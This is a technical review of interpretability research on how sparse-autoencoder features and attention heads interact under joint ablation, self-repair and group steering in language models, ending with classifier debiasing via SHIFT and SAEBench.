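*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to explain why removing one component at a time can miss the causes of a network's output. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so testing each throw separately suggests that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Features A and B are in the same position under the "either" rule.

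In a related case, preemption, one cause keeps the other from having any effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's arrives too late to hit it. Similarly, a later component in a network may contribute only when an earlier one is missing, so researchers can find the later component only by removing the earlier one first. Two features, A and B, in the same layer are a simpler case, because removing A doesn't change B's activation. If one can replace the other, it must be because of how later layers combine their contributions.

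When Mueller's paper was written, researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller also notes that when one output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

### The four rules under joint ablation

For an image on which A and B both fire, the four decision rules of the invented example predict these drops in the margin:

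| Rule | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Let m(A, B) be the margin with both features in place, m(A) the margin with only A, m(B) the margin with only B, and m(neither) the margin without them. The interaction is

m(A, B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither)

The interaction is the sum of the two separate drops minus the joint drop. When it is zero, the joint drop equals the sum of the separate drops. When it is negative, the joint drop is larger than that sum, because each feature had been compensating for the loss of the other. When it is positive, the joint drop is smaller, because removing one feature already causes much of it. The interaction doesn't distinguish "only A" from "sum", but the separate drops do, so researchers need to remove each feature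 alone and both together.

A single score per feature can't replace this calculation. The Shapley value, a common way to divide an outcome among its causes, averages the gain from adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. For A, this is the mean of m(A) − m(neither) and m(A, B) − m(B). Under "sum", both gains are 1. Under "either", A adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and under "both" it adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 1 under all three rules. Their values differ only under the "only A" rule, where A's is 2 and B's is 0.

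The results also depend on whether researchers remove features or add them. Starting from an image without A and B, adding A, B or both raises the margin by 2, 2 and 2 respectively under "either", and by 0, 0 and 2 under "both". These are the drops from the table with the two rules swapped. Under "either", adding the features one at a time therefore shows that each one affects the margin, although removing them one at a time doesn't. Mueller therefore recommends removing a component where it is active and inserting a high activation where it isn't.

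### When two features can interact

Removing a silent feature has no effect, so two features can interact in this way only on inputs where both fire. Co-activation is therefore useful for choosing pairs to test. If 50 features fire at a token, they form only 1,225 of the billions of possible pairs in a large dictionary.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula for the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. Applied to two features that fire at the same token of a smooth network, it becomes

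interaction = z₁z₂(d₁·Hd₂)

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the margin, averaged over the region between the four activation vectors in the calculation. It measures how the margin's sensitivity to one direction changes as the activation vector moves along another. With a linear last layer, H is zero and features never interact. In deeper layers, the interaction tends to grow with the product of the two activations.

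Even two features with identical contributions may not be backups for each other. Suppose each adds 1 along the same direction, and the margin is +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. Removing one feature lowers the total from 2 to 1. This has no effect if the threshold is 1, because either feature is enough, but it changes the margin to −1 if the threshold is 1.5, because the network then needs both.

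Counting flipped decisions can also make additive features look like backups. If the margin is 3 and features A and B each contribute 2 to it, removing either one leaves a margin of 1 and removing both leaves −1. Only the joint removal flips the decision, but the margin drops by 2 for each feature alone and by 4 for both, so the interaction is zero.

### Additivity among sixteen features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the effects of features add up in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the highest activations at one token and removed random subsets of them, keeping the reconstruction error and all other features in place. They recorded a score for each subset, which in most tasks was the margin between two answers. Their additivity residual is the share of the variance in this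 score that remains after fitting the best sum of single-feature effects. The residual is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, apart from a constant.

The residual does not distinguish the invented rules "either" and "both". Under "either", the four possible subsets give margins of 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a variance of 0.75. The best additive fit predicts 1.5 with both features, 0.5 with one and −0.5 with neither. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and the residual is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Under "both", the best fit predicts 0.5 with both features, −0.5 with one and −1.5 with neither. The variance is the same and each prediction is again off by 0.5, so the residual is also one third.

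The residual depends on the square of the interaction, so it is the same whether two features can replace each other or are both required. Researchers can tell these cases apart by the sign of the interaction, which they can read from a fitted model with a separate term for each pair of features.

Ma and colleagues tested three models on six tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject. The median residual in the 18 settings ranged from about 0.015 to 0.08, so single-feature effects typically explained at least 92% of the variance. This doesn't rule out strong interactions in particular pairs. Suppose A and B follow the "either" rule and 14 other features each add 1 to the margin independently. The margin's variance is then 0.75 + 14 × 0.25 = 4.25, and the residual is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06. That is within the observed range, although A and B are perfect backups for each other.

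In all 18 settings, the residual was lower for the autoencoder's features than for random rotations of them. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that have the same sum and span the same directions. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 versus 0.120) and tiny for comparing numbers in the same model (0.0646 versus 0.0656).

The result shows that additivity depends on how one divides the activations, but it doesn't show that the features match concepts. A score that depends on only one of the 16 features has a residual of zero, because any response to a single on-off choice is additive. After a rotation, the same score depends on many mixtures of features. The autoencoder's advantage may therefore come partly from effects concentrated in a few features.

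Adding pair terms to the model improved its predictions for new subsets in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Sixteen features have 120 pairs and 65,536 possible subsets, but Ma and colleagues fitted all the pair terms using 256 subsets per prompt. With 160 subsets, the pair terms improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings.

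The residual also tended to be higher in early layers, where more of the network lies between the features and the output. For a copying task in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. This fits the formula, in which halving both activations reduces the interaction to about a quarter but the separate effects only to about half.

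Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They chose 16 steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over layers 12 to 30, and tested combinations of them on 1,400 exam questions. Single-direction effects explained about 36% of the variance in accuracy, and including pair terms raised this to 61%. An edit at an early layer changes what later edits act on, so these directions should interact more than features of one layer. Accuracy also scores each answer as right or wrong, so it can jump where a margin would change smoothly.

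### Backup and dependence among attention heads

Researchers rarely have prior evidence about which components replace each other, but they do for the sentences about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that are important for the task. Some, called "name movers", copy the missing name into the answer, and others seemed to act as their backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads one at a time and together, by replacing each head's output with its output on a similar prompt that repeats no name.

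One head behaved like a backup. Removing it lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact network but by 0.31 after the name movers were removed, an interaction of −0.26. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction with the opposite sign.) But three other heads labelled as backups had interactions with the name movers of at most 0.02 in magnitude. A component that looks like a backup may therefore have an independent effect, and only joint ablation can show this.

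The opposite pattern appeared among heads that work in sequence. Nine heads help detect that a name is repeated, and four later heads use this information to keep the repeated name out of the answer. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had positive interactions, up to 0.50. Removing either member of a pair disrupts the same sequence, so removing the second adds less. This is the pattern of the "both" rule, although the two heads do different jobs.

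Adding and removing also had very different effects in practice. Restoring one name mover's normal output in a run on the altered prompt raised the margin by 2.58, but removing that head from the intact network lowered it by only 0.29. The head ranked first of 144 by the first test and twelfth by the second. The two tests agree much better when the two prompts are similar. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996.

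Removing more components can do less damage. Removing the 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 when the 26 were in place and lowered it by 1.08 when the 26 were removed.

### Joint ablations in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that removing features together from Geneformer had less effect than the separate removals suggested. Geneformer is a network trained on measurements of gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov chose eight triples of features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and removed every combination within each triple in 200 cells. In seven triples, all three features came from the same biological pathway, such as vesicle transport. The eighth combined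 the response to DNA damage with cell division. Kendiukhov measured the change in autoencoder features at layer 17, not the margin of a decision.

The redundancy ratio divides the size of the joint effect by the total size of the separate effects:

ratio = |effect of removing A, B and C| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

One sentence in the study describes this ratio the other way round, but the formula in the methods matches how the study classifies its results. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and averaged 0.59 for triples from the same pathway. Across 5,000 cases, each a triple and a layer-17 feature it affected, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in 7 (0.14%) and fell short of it in 94.1%.

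Removing a third feature usually added very little once two were gone, which does not fit Kendiukhov's conclusion that the features of a pathway carry redundant copies of the same information. If any one of three copies were enough, removing the first two would do little and removing the last would do most of the damage, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the separate drops would be above 1. For the invented rules, this ratio is 1 under "sum" and has no finite value under "either", where the separate drops are zero. It is 0.5 under "both" and would be one third if a network needed all three features, so a lower ratio for triples than for pairs is not a sign of redundancy either.

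Kendiukhov's removal results fit dependence better than redundancy, though three other explanations are possible. Redundancy would make sense if Kendiukhov had added the features instead and found that each contributed less than the one before.

One possible explanation is that an autoencoder feature's activation can't fall below zero. Suppose a layer-17 feature has an activation of 3, and removing any one of three other features lowers it by 2. Removing two or all three of them together then lowers it by only 3. The ratio of the combined drop to the sum of the separate drops is 0.75 for pairs and 0.5 for triples, close to the observed values.

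Another explanation is that the features form a chain, since they come from three successive layers. Kendiukhov traced such chains in a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026). Removing a layer-0 feature for DNA damage strongly reduced a similar feature at layer 5, and removing the layer-5 feature strongly reduced a layer-17 feature for cell division. In such a chain, removing two features would add little to removing one. In one set of the study's Geneformer experiments, 80.1% of the traced effects were reductions. Kendiukhov concludes that features mostly encode necessary rather than redundant information. This conclusion fits the joint ablations better than the redundancy reading does.

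The measure itself could also lower the ratio. It adds the sizes of the separate effects without their signs, so effects of −1 and +0.5 that add up to −0.5 have a ratio of 0.33. The study also divides each average change by a standard deviation that can differ between ablations, so the effects may not add up even if the activations do.

The only triple that crosses two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for the other seven. If the low ratios arose because features from the same pathway carry the same information, we would expect this triple to have a higher ratio. The result therefore suggests a more general cause. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single triple, and its two pathways are related, since DNA damage can stop cells from dividing.

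### Self-repair

Later layers can also mask the effect of removing a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each remaining layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the predicted word's score. After some removals, the direct effect of a later attention layer increased. Several late MLP layers, which process each token separately and normally lowered the predicted word's score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

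Researchers call this self-repair. One suggested cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the developers of this model had not used it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct word's score.

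Part of self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that divides the final activation vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, which makes the divisor smaller and everything that remains larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

Normalisation can also make two features look like partial backups. Suppose A and B each contribute 3 along the direction that determines the margin, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 4. If the network divides the vector by its length, the margin is 6/√52 = 0.83 with both features, 3/5 = 0.60 with one and 0 with neither. Removing either feature alone lowers the margin by 0.23, and removing both lowers it by 0.83, so the interaction is −0.37. The same would happen with any two features that contribute to the margin in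 this way, whatever concepts they represent.

Another part comes from later neurons that partly cancel an earlier component. If the earlier component adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The table compares this with a true spare, which contributes only when the first component is missing. A negative drop in the table means the score rose.

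| | Drop without the earlier component | Drop without the later one | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later component is a spare | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Later component subtracts 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The interaction is negative in both rows, so a negative interaction isn't enough to show that one component can compensate for the other's removal. Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises only if that component had been counteracting the earlier one.

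### Compensation as a fixed opposing weight

Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single clear mechanism, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. On their account, the later components already oppose the earlier component in the intact network, in proportion to its signal. Removing that signal removes the opposition, without the later components reacting to damage.

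Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the decision. They then set these neurons to a series of values, which they call doses. If a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, dose λ sets it to

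(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own activation, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's activation. The usual kinds of ablation also correspond to doses, but researchers don't choose them. If a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and at 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives λ = −1.5, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" stronger than the false statement's own. If the activations are 4 and 3, setting it to zero gives λ = −7.

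This problem is smaller for a sparse feature that fires on one statement and is inactive on its partner. Setting such a feature to zero gives λ = −1, the same as swapping the two activations. But a feature that fires on both statements has the same problem as a neuron.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later directions, such as single neurons, contributed to the margin. They fitted a straight line to each direction's contribution:

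contribution = constant + γλ

A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

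These results are good evidence against a switch that turns on only after the core's signal falls below some level. They are weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range and the response levelled off at doses beyond −1. The counts of counterweights and relays don't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false".

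A direction with a negative slope may oppose the core in the intact network (λ = 1), or it may be a spare that contributes nothing there and gradually more as λ falls. The sign of its contribution at λ = 1 distinguishes the two. In each of the four models, the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely lowered the margin in the intact network, so it was already opposing the core.

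They also tested the heads that seemed to be backups in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small that their intervention could affect, seven followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. The two accounts of self-repair differ on how much normalisation contributes. It explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The difference may come partly from the interventions, because removing a head's output often shortens the activation vector, while exchanging a neuron's activation for its partner's may not.

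Three of the four models had two core neurons. At low doses, changing both neurons together altered the later directions by more than the sum of the separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when they change only one. The same could happen with two co-activating features that carry the same evidence for a class.

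## Intervening on whole groups of features

A cluster of 20 features has more than a million subsets, so researchers can't test removing each one. They usually remove or strengthen the whole group at once. If this changes the decision, the group contains something the classifier can use. But the group may include features that contribute nothing, and an equally large group chosen in some other way might have had as much effect.

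### Necessary groups and sufficient groups

A group is necessary for a decision if the network no longer reaches the decision without it. It is sufficient if the network still reaches the decision when only that group keeps its activations and everything else is set to a reference value. On an image where A and B both fire, A and B are each sufficient but not necessary under the invented rule "either", and each necessary but not sufficient under "both". The pair is necessary and sufficient under all four rules, including "only A", where B does nothing, so a group can pass both tests even if some of its members don't affect the decision.

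Marks and colleagues measured both properties for circuits, which are groups of features from many layers with large estimated effects on a decision. Let m be the average margin. They set everything outside the circuit to its average over the task and computed

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the margin with every component at its average. A sufficient circuit has a faithfulness of about 1. To test necessity, they computed the same ratio for the rest of the network with the circuit removed, which should give about 0.

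On subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 100 components in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B reproduced most of the margin. Reproducing half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuits also included reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. Removing only a few features eliminated the models' ability to do the task. That is far fewer components than it took to reproduce the margin, so a large drop after ablation is poor evidence that a group contains most of the computation.

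Makelov and colleagues apply the same distinction to an autoencoder's whole reconstruction. Their sufficiency score is the average margin with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, divided by the average margin of the intact network. Their necessity score is

1 − |m(average + error) − m(average)| / |m(original) − m(average)|

Suppose the margin is 3.3 in the intact network, 0.3 when every activation vector is set to its average, and 0.9 when each input also keeps its own reconstruction error. The error alone restores 0.6 of the 3.0 lost, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

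### Components for countries, words and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built groups from co-activation and then intervened on them. They used Gemma 2 2B, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features at each layer, and questions that combine a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". Their method has five steps:

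1. Run a prompt with three worked examples that ends in an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital city of China is".
2. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at some token.
3. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, along with any that have no links left.
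5. Treat each connected component of the remaining graph as a group.

They removed each component and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. For most prompts, only two or three components had a much larger effect than the others.

To decide which component represented a country and which a relation, Deng and colleagues looked at how the model's answers changed when they removed each one. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% on the China prompt. After they removed one component, the most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals of other countries, so they took this component to represent China. Removing another component made "the" the most likely word, followed by "China" and "Beijing", as one would expect if the model had lost the relation between a country and its capital.

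In the tasks on translating words and transforming verbs, no single component gave such clear results, so the researchers combined several that had large effects. They therefore used co-activation to find candidate groups of features and interventions to choose among them. They could not have chosen using the published feature descriptions instead, because none of the descriptions for components from the prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

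The main test used differently worded questions without worked examples. Deng and colleagues removed the component for the concept or relation in the question and amplified another, raising each feature in it to a fixed fraction of that feature's highest observed activation. They counted the intervention as successful if the model gave the right answer for the amplified component. For example, asked for China's capital with "China" removed and "Nigeria" amplified, the model should answer "Abuja".

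| What they changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar results for country facts (93%, 97% and 92%).

The low averages for verbs combine very different results. Changing the relation worked in 81% of cases for "first letter" and 31% for "capitalise", but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. When the relation was the past tense, attempts to switch the verb to "sink" sometimes produced "sought" or "slid" instead of "sank". Deng and colleagues suggest that the component for "sink" may represent words that begin with s.

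The success rates are somewhat optimistic. For each task, Deng and colleagues tried 20 amplification strengths and reported the one with the highest success on the test itself. This choice matters, since changing the country worked in 96% of cases at a strength of 0.10 but only 54% at 0.20. Also, in 12 of the 270 country tests, the original answer already counted as correct for the new country, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the answer lists give English as the main language of Nigeria, the UK and the US.

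Even so, general damage to the model would not make it answer "Abuja" to a question about China. The country components carry information about particular countries in a form the model can use. But each test removes one component and amplifies another, so the success rates don't show how much each change contributes.

### Does co-activation pick out a unit?

Deng and colleagues compared each component with its strongest single feature, the one whose removal changed the model's output most. For country facts, intervening on the whole component succeeded more often than intervening on the single feature, whether the target was the concept (96% vs. 83%), the relation (93% vs. 83%) or both (90% vs. 75%). They conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features.

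The whole component works better than a single feature, but one feature alone achieves most of the component's success. The component may also have an advantage simply because it is larger and acts at many layers. Deng and colleagues don't report the strength they used for single features, and a strength tuned for groups would probably be too weak for one feature. They report this comparison only for country facts, where the components worked best.

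A better comparison would be with a group of the same size, made up of the features with the largest individual effects, whether or not they co-activate. If this group did equally well, co-activation would add nothing to the selection. Another control would be random groups of that size whose features fire about as often and as strongly as the component's. Deng and colleagues report neither test. Removing most of the prompt's other components had little effect, which is a partial control, but those components differ from the selected ones in size and strength.

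The short prompts also make a correlation above 0.9 easy to reach. A prompt like the one about China has about 30 tokens, and "China" is one of them. Any two features that fire only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1. Features for "Asia", "communist government" and "words that begin with Ch" would therefore all be linked. The worked examples help exclude more general features. In a prompt of 32 tokens, a feature that fires equally on four country names has a correlation of only 0.48 with one that fires on "China" alone.

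For countries and translation, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that recurred across prompts, such as those in the China components for both capital and currency. This shows that the features respond reliably to the word. But the country's name appears once in each of these prompts too, so features linked only by that word will still be grouped together. Longer texts that mention China in different contexts would be a harder test of the grouping.

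The links also run only between adjacent layers. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction written at an early layer can persist through many later ones. The autoencoders at two neighbouring layers may then each have a "China" feature, with almost perfectly correlated activations, because both detect the same direction. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and the one for China spanned nearly all layers. Such a component may be largely one piece of information that many autoencoders detect in turn. Amplifying it would then push the model repeatedly in nearly the same direction, which could explain why this works better than amplifying a single feature. One could test this by removing the component's features at one layer and checking whether those at later layers stop firing, as in the chains that Kendiukhov traced in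 Geneformer.

### Specificity and silent features

Deng and colleagues also checked whether removing a component damaged answers that shouldn't depend on it. The model answered every question correctly before the intervention. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, leaving out questions about the removed concept and relation.

| Components removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
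|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The low values are more informative than the high ones. Features for Nigeria will mostly be inactive on a question about China, so removing them could hardly change the answer. Removing verb components, however, lowered accuracy on all three tasks by 27 to 37 points, so these components must include features the model depends on more generally, which also helps explain their low steering success.

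In a trial with transcoders, steering succeeded in only about 27% of cases. For some prompts, Deng and colleagues could remove almost all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to relevant information in the transcoders' reconstruction error. A group of features found by co-activation would miss any such information, because it can include only what the dictionary has captured.

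### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, also found that a group of features can have an effect that its members lack individually. They studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, that are more active when it answers questions such as "what fascinates you?" than when it gives practical instructions. People would label these features "philosophy of mind", "AI disclaimer" and "wonder". Their decoder directions are nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.24.

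Subtracting any one of these three directions, scaled by 500, from the model's activations left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three at that scale turned the same instructions into text that kept its grammatical structure but was filled with placeholder words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe any one feature as replaceable but the group as necessary for coherent content.

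Suppressing three directions also disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, so the researchers compared the group with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the group suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage therefore depends on which directions are changed as well as on the size of the change.

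The claim of joint necessity goes further than this evidence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the same amount regardless of how active the features were. On a recipe, where these features are probably weak or inactive, this not only removes their contributions but also pushes the activation vector, whose average length on the prompts is about 1,577, far in the opposite direction. Removing only the actual contributions would test necessity directly. Random directions are also an imperfect control, because most directions in the space don't correspond to any feature. Suppressing three other features from the same dictionary would show whether the effect is specific to this group.

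### Co-activation as a predictor of side effects

Steering a feature, meaning adding its decoder direction to the activations, often changes more than a researcher intends. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether statistics collected beforehand, including co-activation, can predict these unintended changes. Duan steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured stability and spread. Stability is high if a feature changes the scores of possible next words in the same way across texts. Spread is the number of features in a fixed set at a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05.

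The co-activation statistics describe how many other features fire together with a given one and how evenly its firing is shared among them. Duan fitted a regression to some of the features, then correlated its predicted ranking of the remaining features with their measured ranking. A correlation of 0 means no predictive value. "Decoder and encoder geometry" in the table covers properties such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, and "combined" uses every statistic except the strength of activation.

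| Model and outcome | Co-activation | Decoder and encoder geometry | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, stability | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, spread | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M, stability | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M, spread | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, stability | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B, spread | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Co-activation alone predicted little in these three models. It predicted more in Llama-3.1-8B after Duan corrected stability for the size of the effect and the feature's usual activation. The correlation was then 0.21 for co-activation, 0.15 for geometry and 0.37 for the combined statistics.

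Duan also used the predictions to pick features that should steer cleanly and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2 Small, features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and had less spread for the same size of effect. In each of the other models, the main set of predictors clearly improved only one outcome. Stability improved in Pythia-70M, while spread improved in Llama-3.1-8B and, very slightly, in Gemma-2-2B. The GPT-2 selection used geometry alone, so co-activation did not contribute to the best result.

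These statistics show how many partners a feature has, but not which features they are. It is still unknown whether steering a feature mainly disturbs the features that usually fire with it. Checking this would test more directly whether a co-activating group behaves as a unit.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

When two cues always occur together, removing a group of features can show which cue a classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues did this with their classifier trained on male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its answers mostly followed gender. Its accuracies imply that it correctly labelled about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses.

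Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, first estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error on the biased training data. The estimate averages the gradient over ten steps between the feature's activation and zero. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in a second classifier based on Gemma-2-2B. They then read texts on which each feature fires strongly, looked at the words it promotes, and judged whether it was relevant to a person's profession. They judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women, and set these to zero.

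As an optional last step, they retrained the final linear classifier on the same biased data, with those features still set to zero. The table gives percent accuracy on balanced data. An ideal profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
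|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
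| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT almost eliminated both classifiers' dependence on gender. In Gemma-2-2B it also made the classification of professions worse, as one might expect after removing 43 of the 46 most influential features, but retraining completely reversed this. Information about profession must therefore have been available all along, although the original classifier made little use of it.

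The retraining result is also the best evidence that the removed features carried most of the usable information about gender. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the new classifier could have relied on it again if it had been easy to read from the activations. The new classifier's answers matched gender only 52% of the time.

Random features are again a weak control. The concept bottleneck, which lets a classifier use only the similarity between an activation vector and a list of chosen concepts, did better than SHIFT without retraining in Gemma-2-2B and worse in Pythia-70M. Neurons are a more informative comparison. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data, which SHIFT didn't have, to pick the neurons that most affected gender accuracy. The results were still worse than SHIFT's because these neurons also mattered for profession. Two cues that coincide perfectly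 in a data set can still be represented by largely separate features, even where they share neurons.

### Why the coincidence has to be broken

Suppose a classifier's margin for "nurse" is 3g + p, where g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and p is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. In the biased data, g and p are always equal, so the margin is +4 or −4 and every answer is correct. Removing the gender term changes the margin to +1 or −1, and every answer is still correct. The margin shrinks by 3, which shows that the classifier used whatever was removed, but these data can't show whether that was gender or profession. For a male nurse, the margin is −3 + 1 = −2 with the gender term and +1 without it. Only cases like this, where g and p differ, show that the original classifier follows gender and the edited one follows profession.

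SHIFT can choose its features without labelled examples of this kind, but it depends on other texts in which gender and profession vary separately. The autoencoders were trained on general text, which mentions many women who are not nurses. Marks and colleagues also used a large general corpus to interpret the features. An autoencoder trained only on the biased biographies would have been unlikely to separate the two concepts.

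Methods that don't use an autoencoder can reduce a classifier's reliance on gender if the match between gender and profession is even slightly imperfect. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) used the same collection of biographies, with two training sets in which gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% and 80% of cases. It compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which favours cues that have the same relationship to the label in every training set. When the correlation with gender was fully reversed at test time, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with invariant risk minimisation. If gender had matched in every case in both sets, as it did for Marks and colleagues, the method would have had no difference between the sets to exploit.

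### Automated versions and their failures

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal. It replaces human judgement with a probe for the unwanted cue, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to that probe. It uses the biographies and a collection of Amazon product reviews. The score is

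(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

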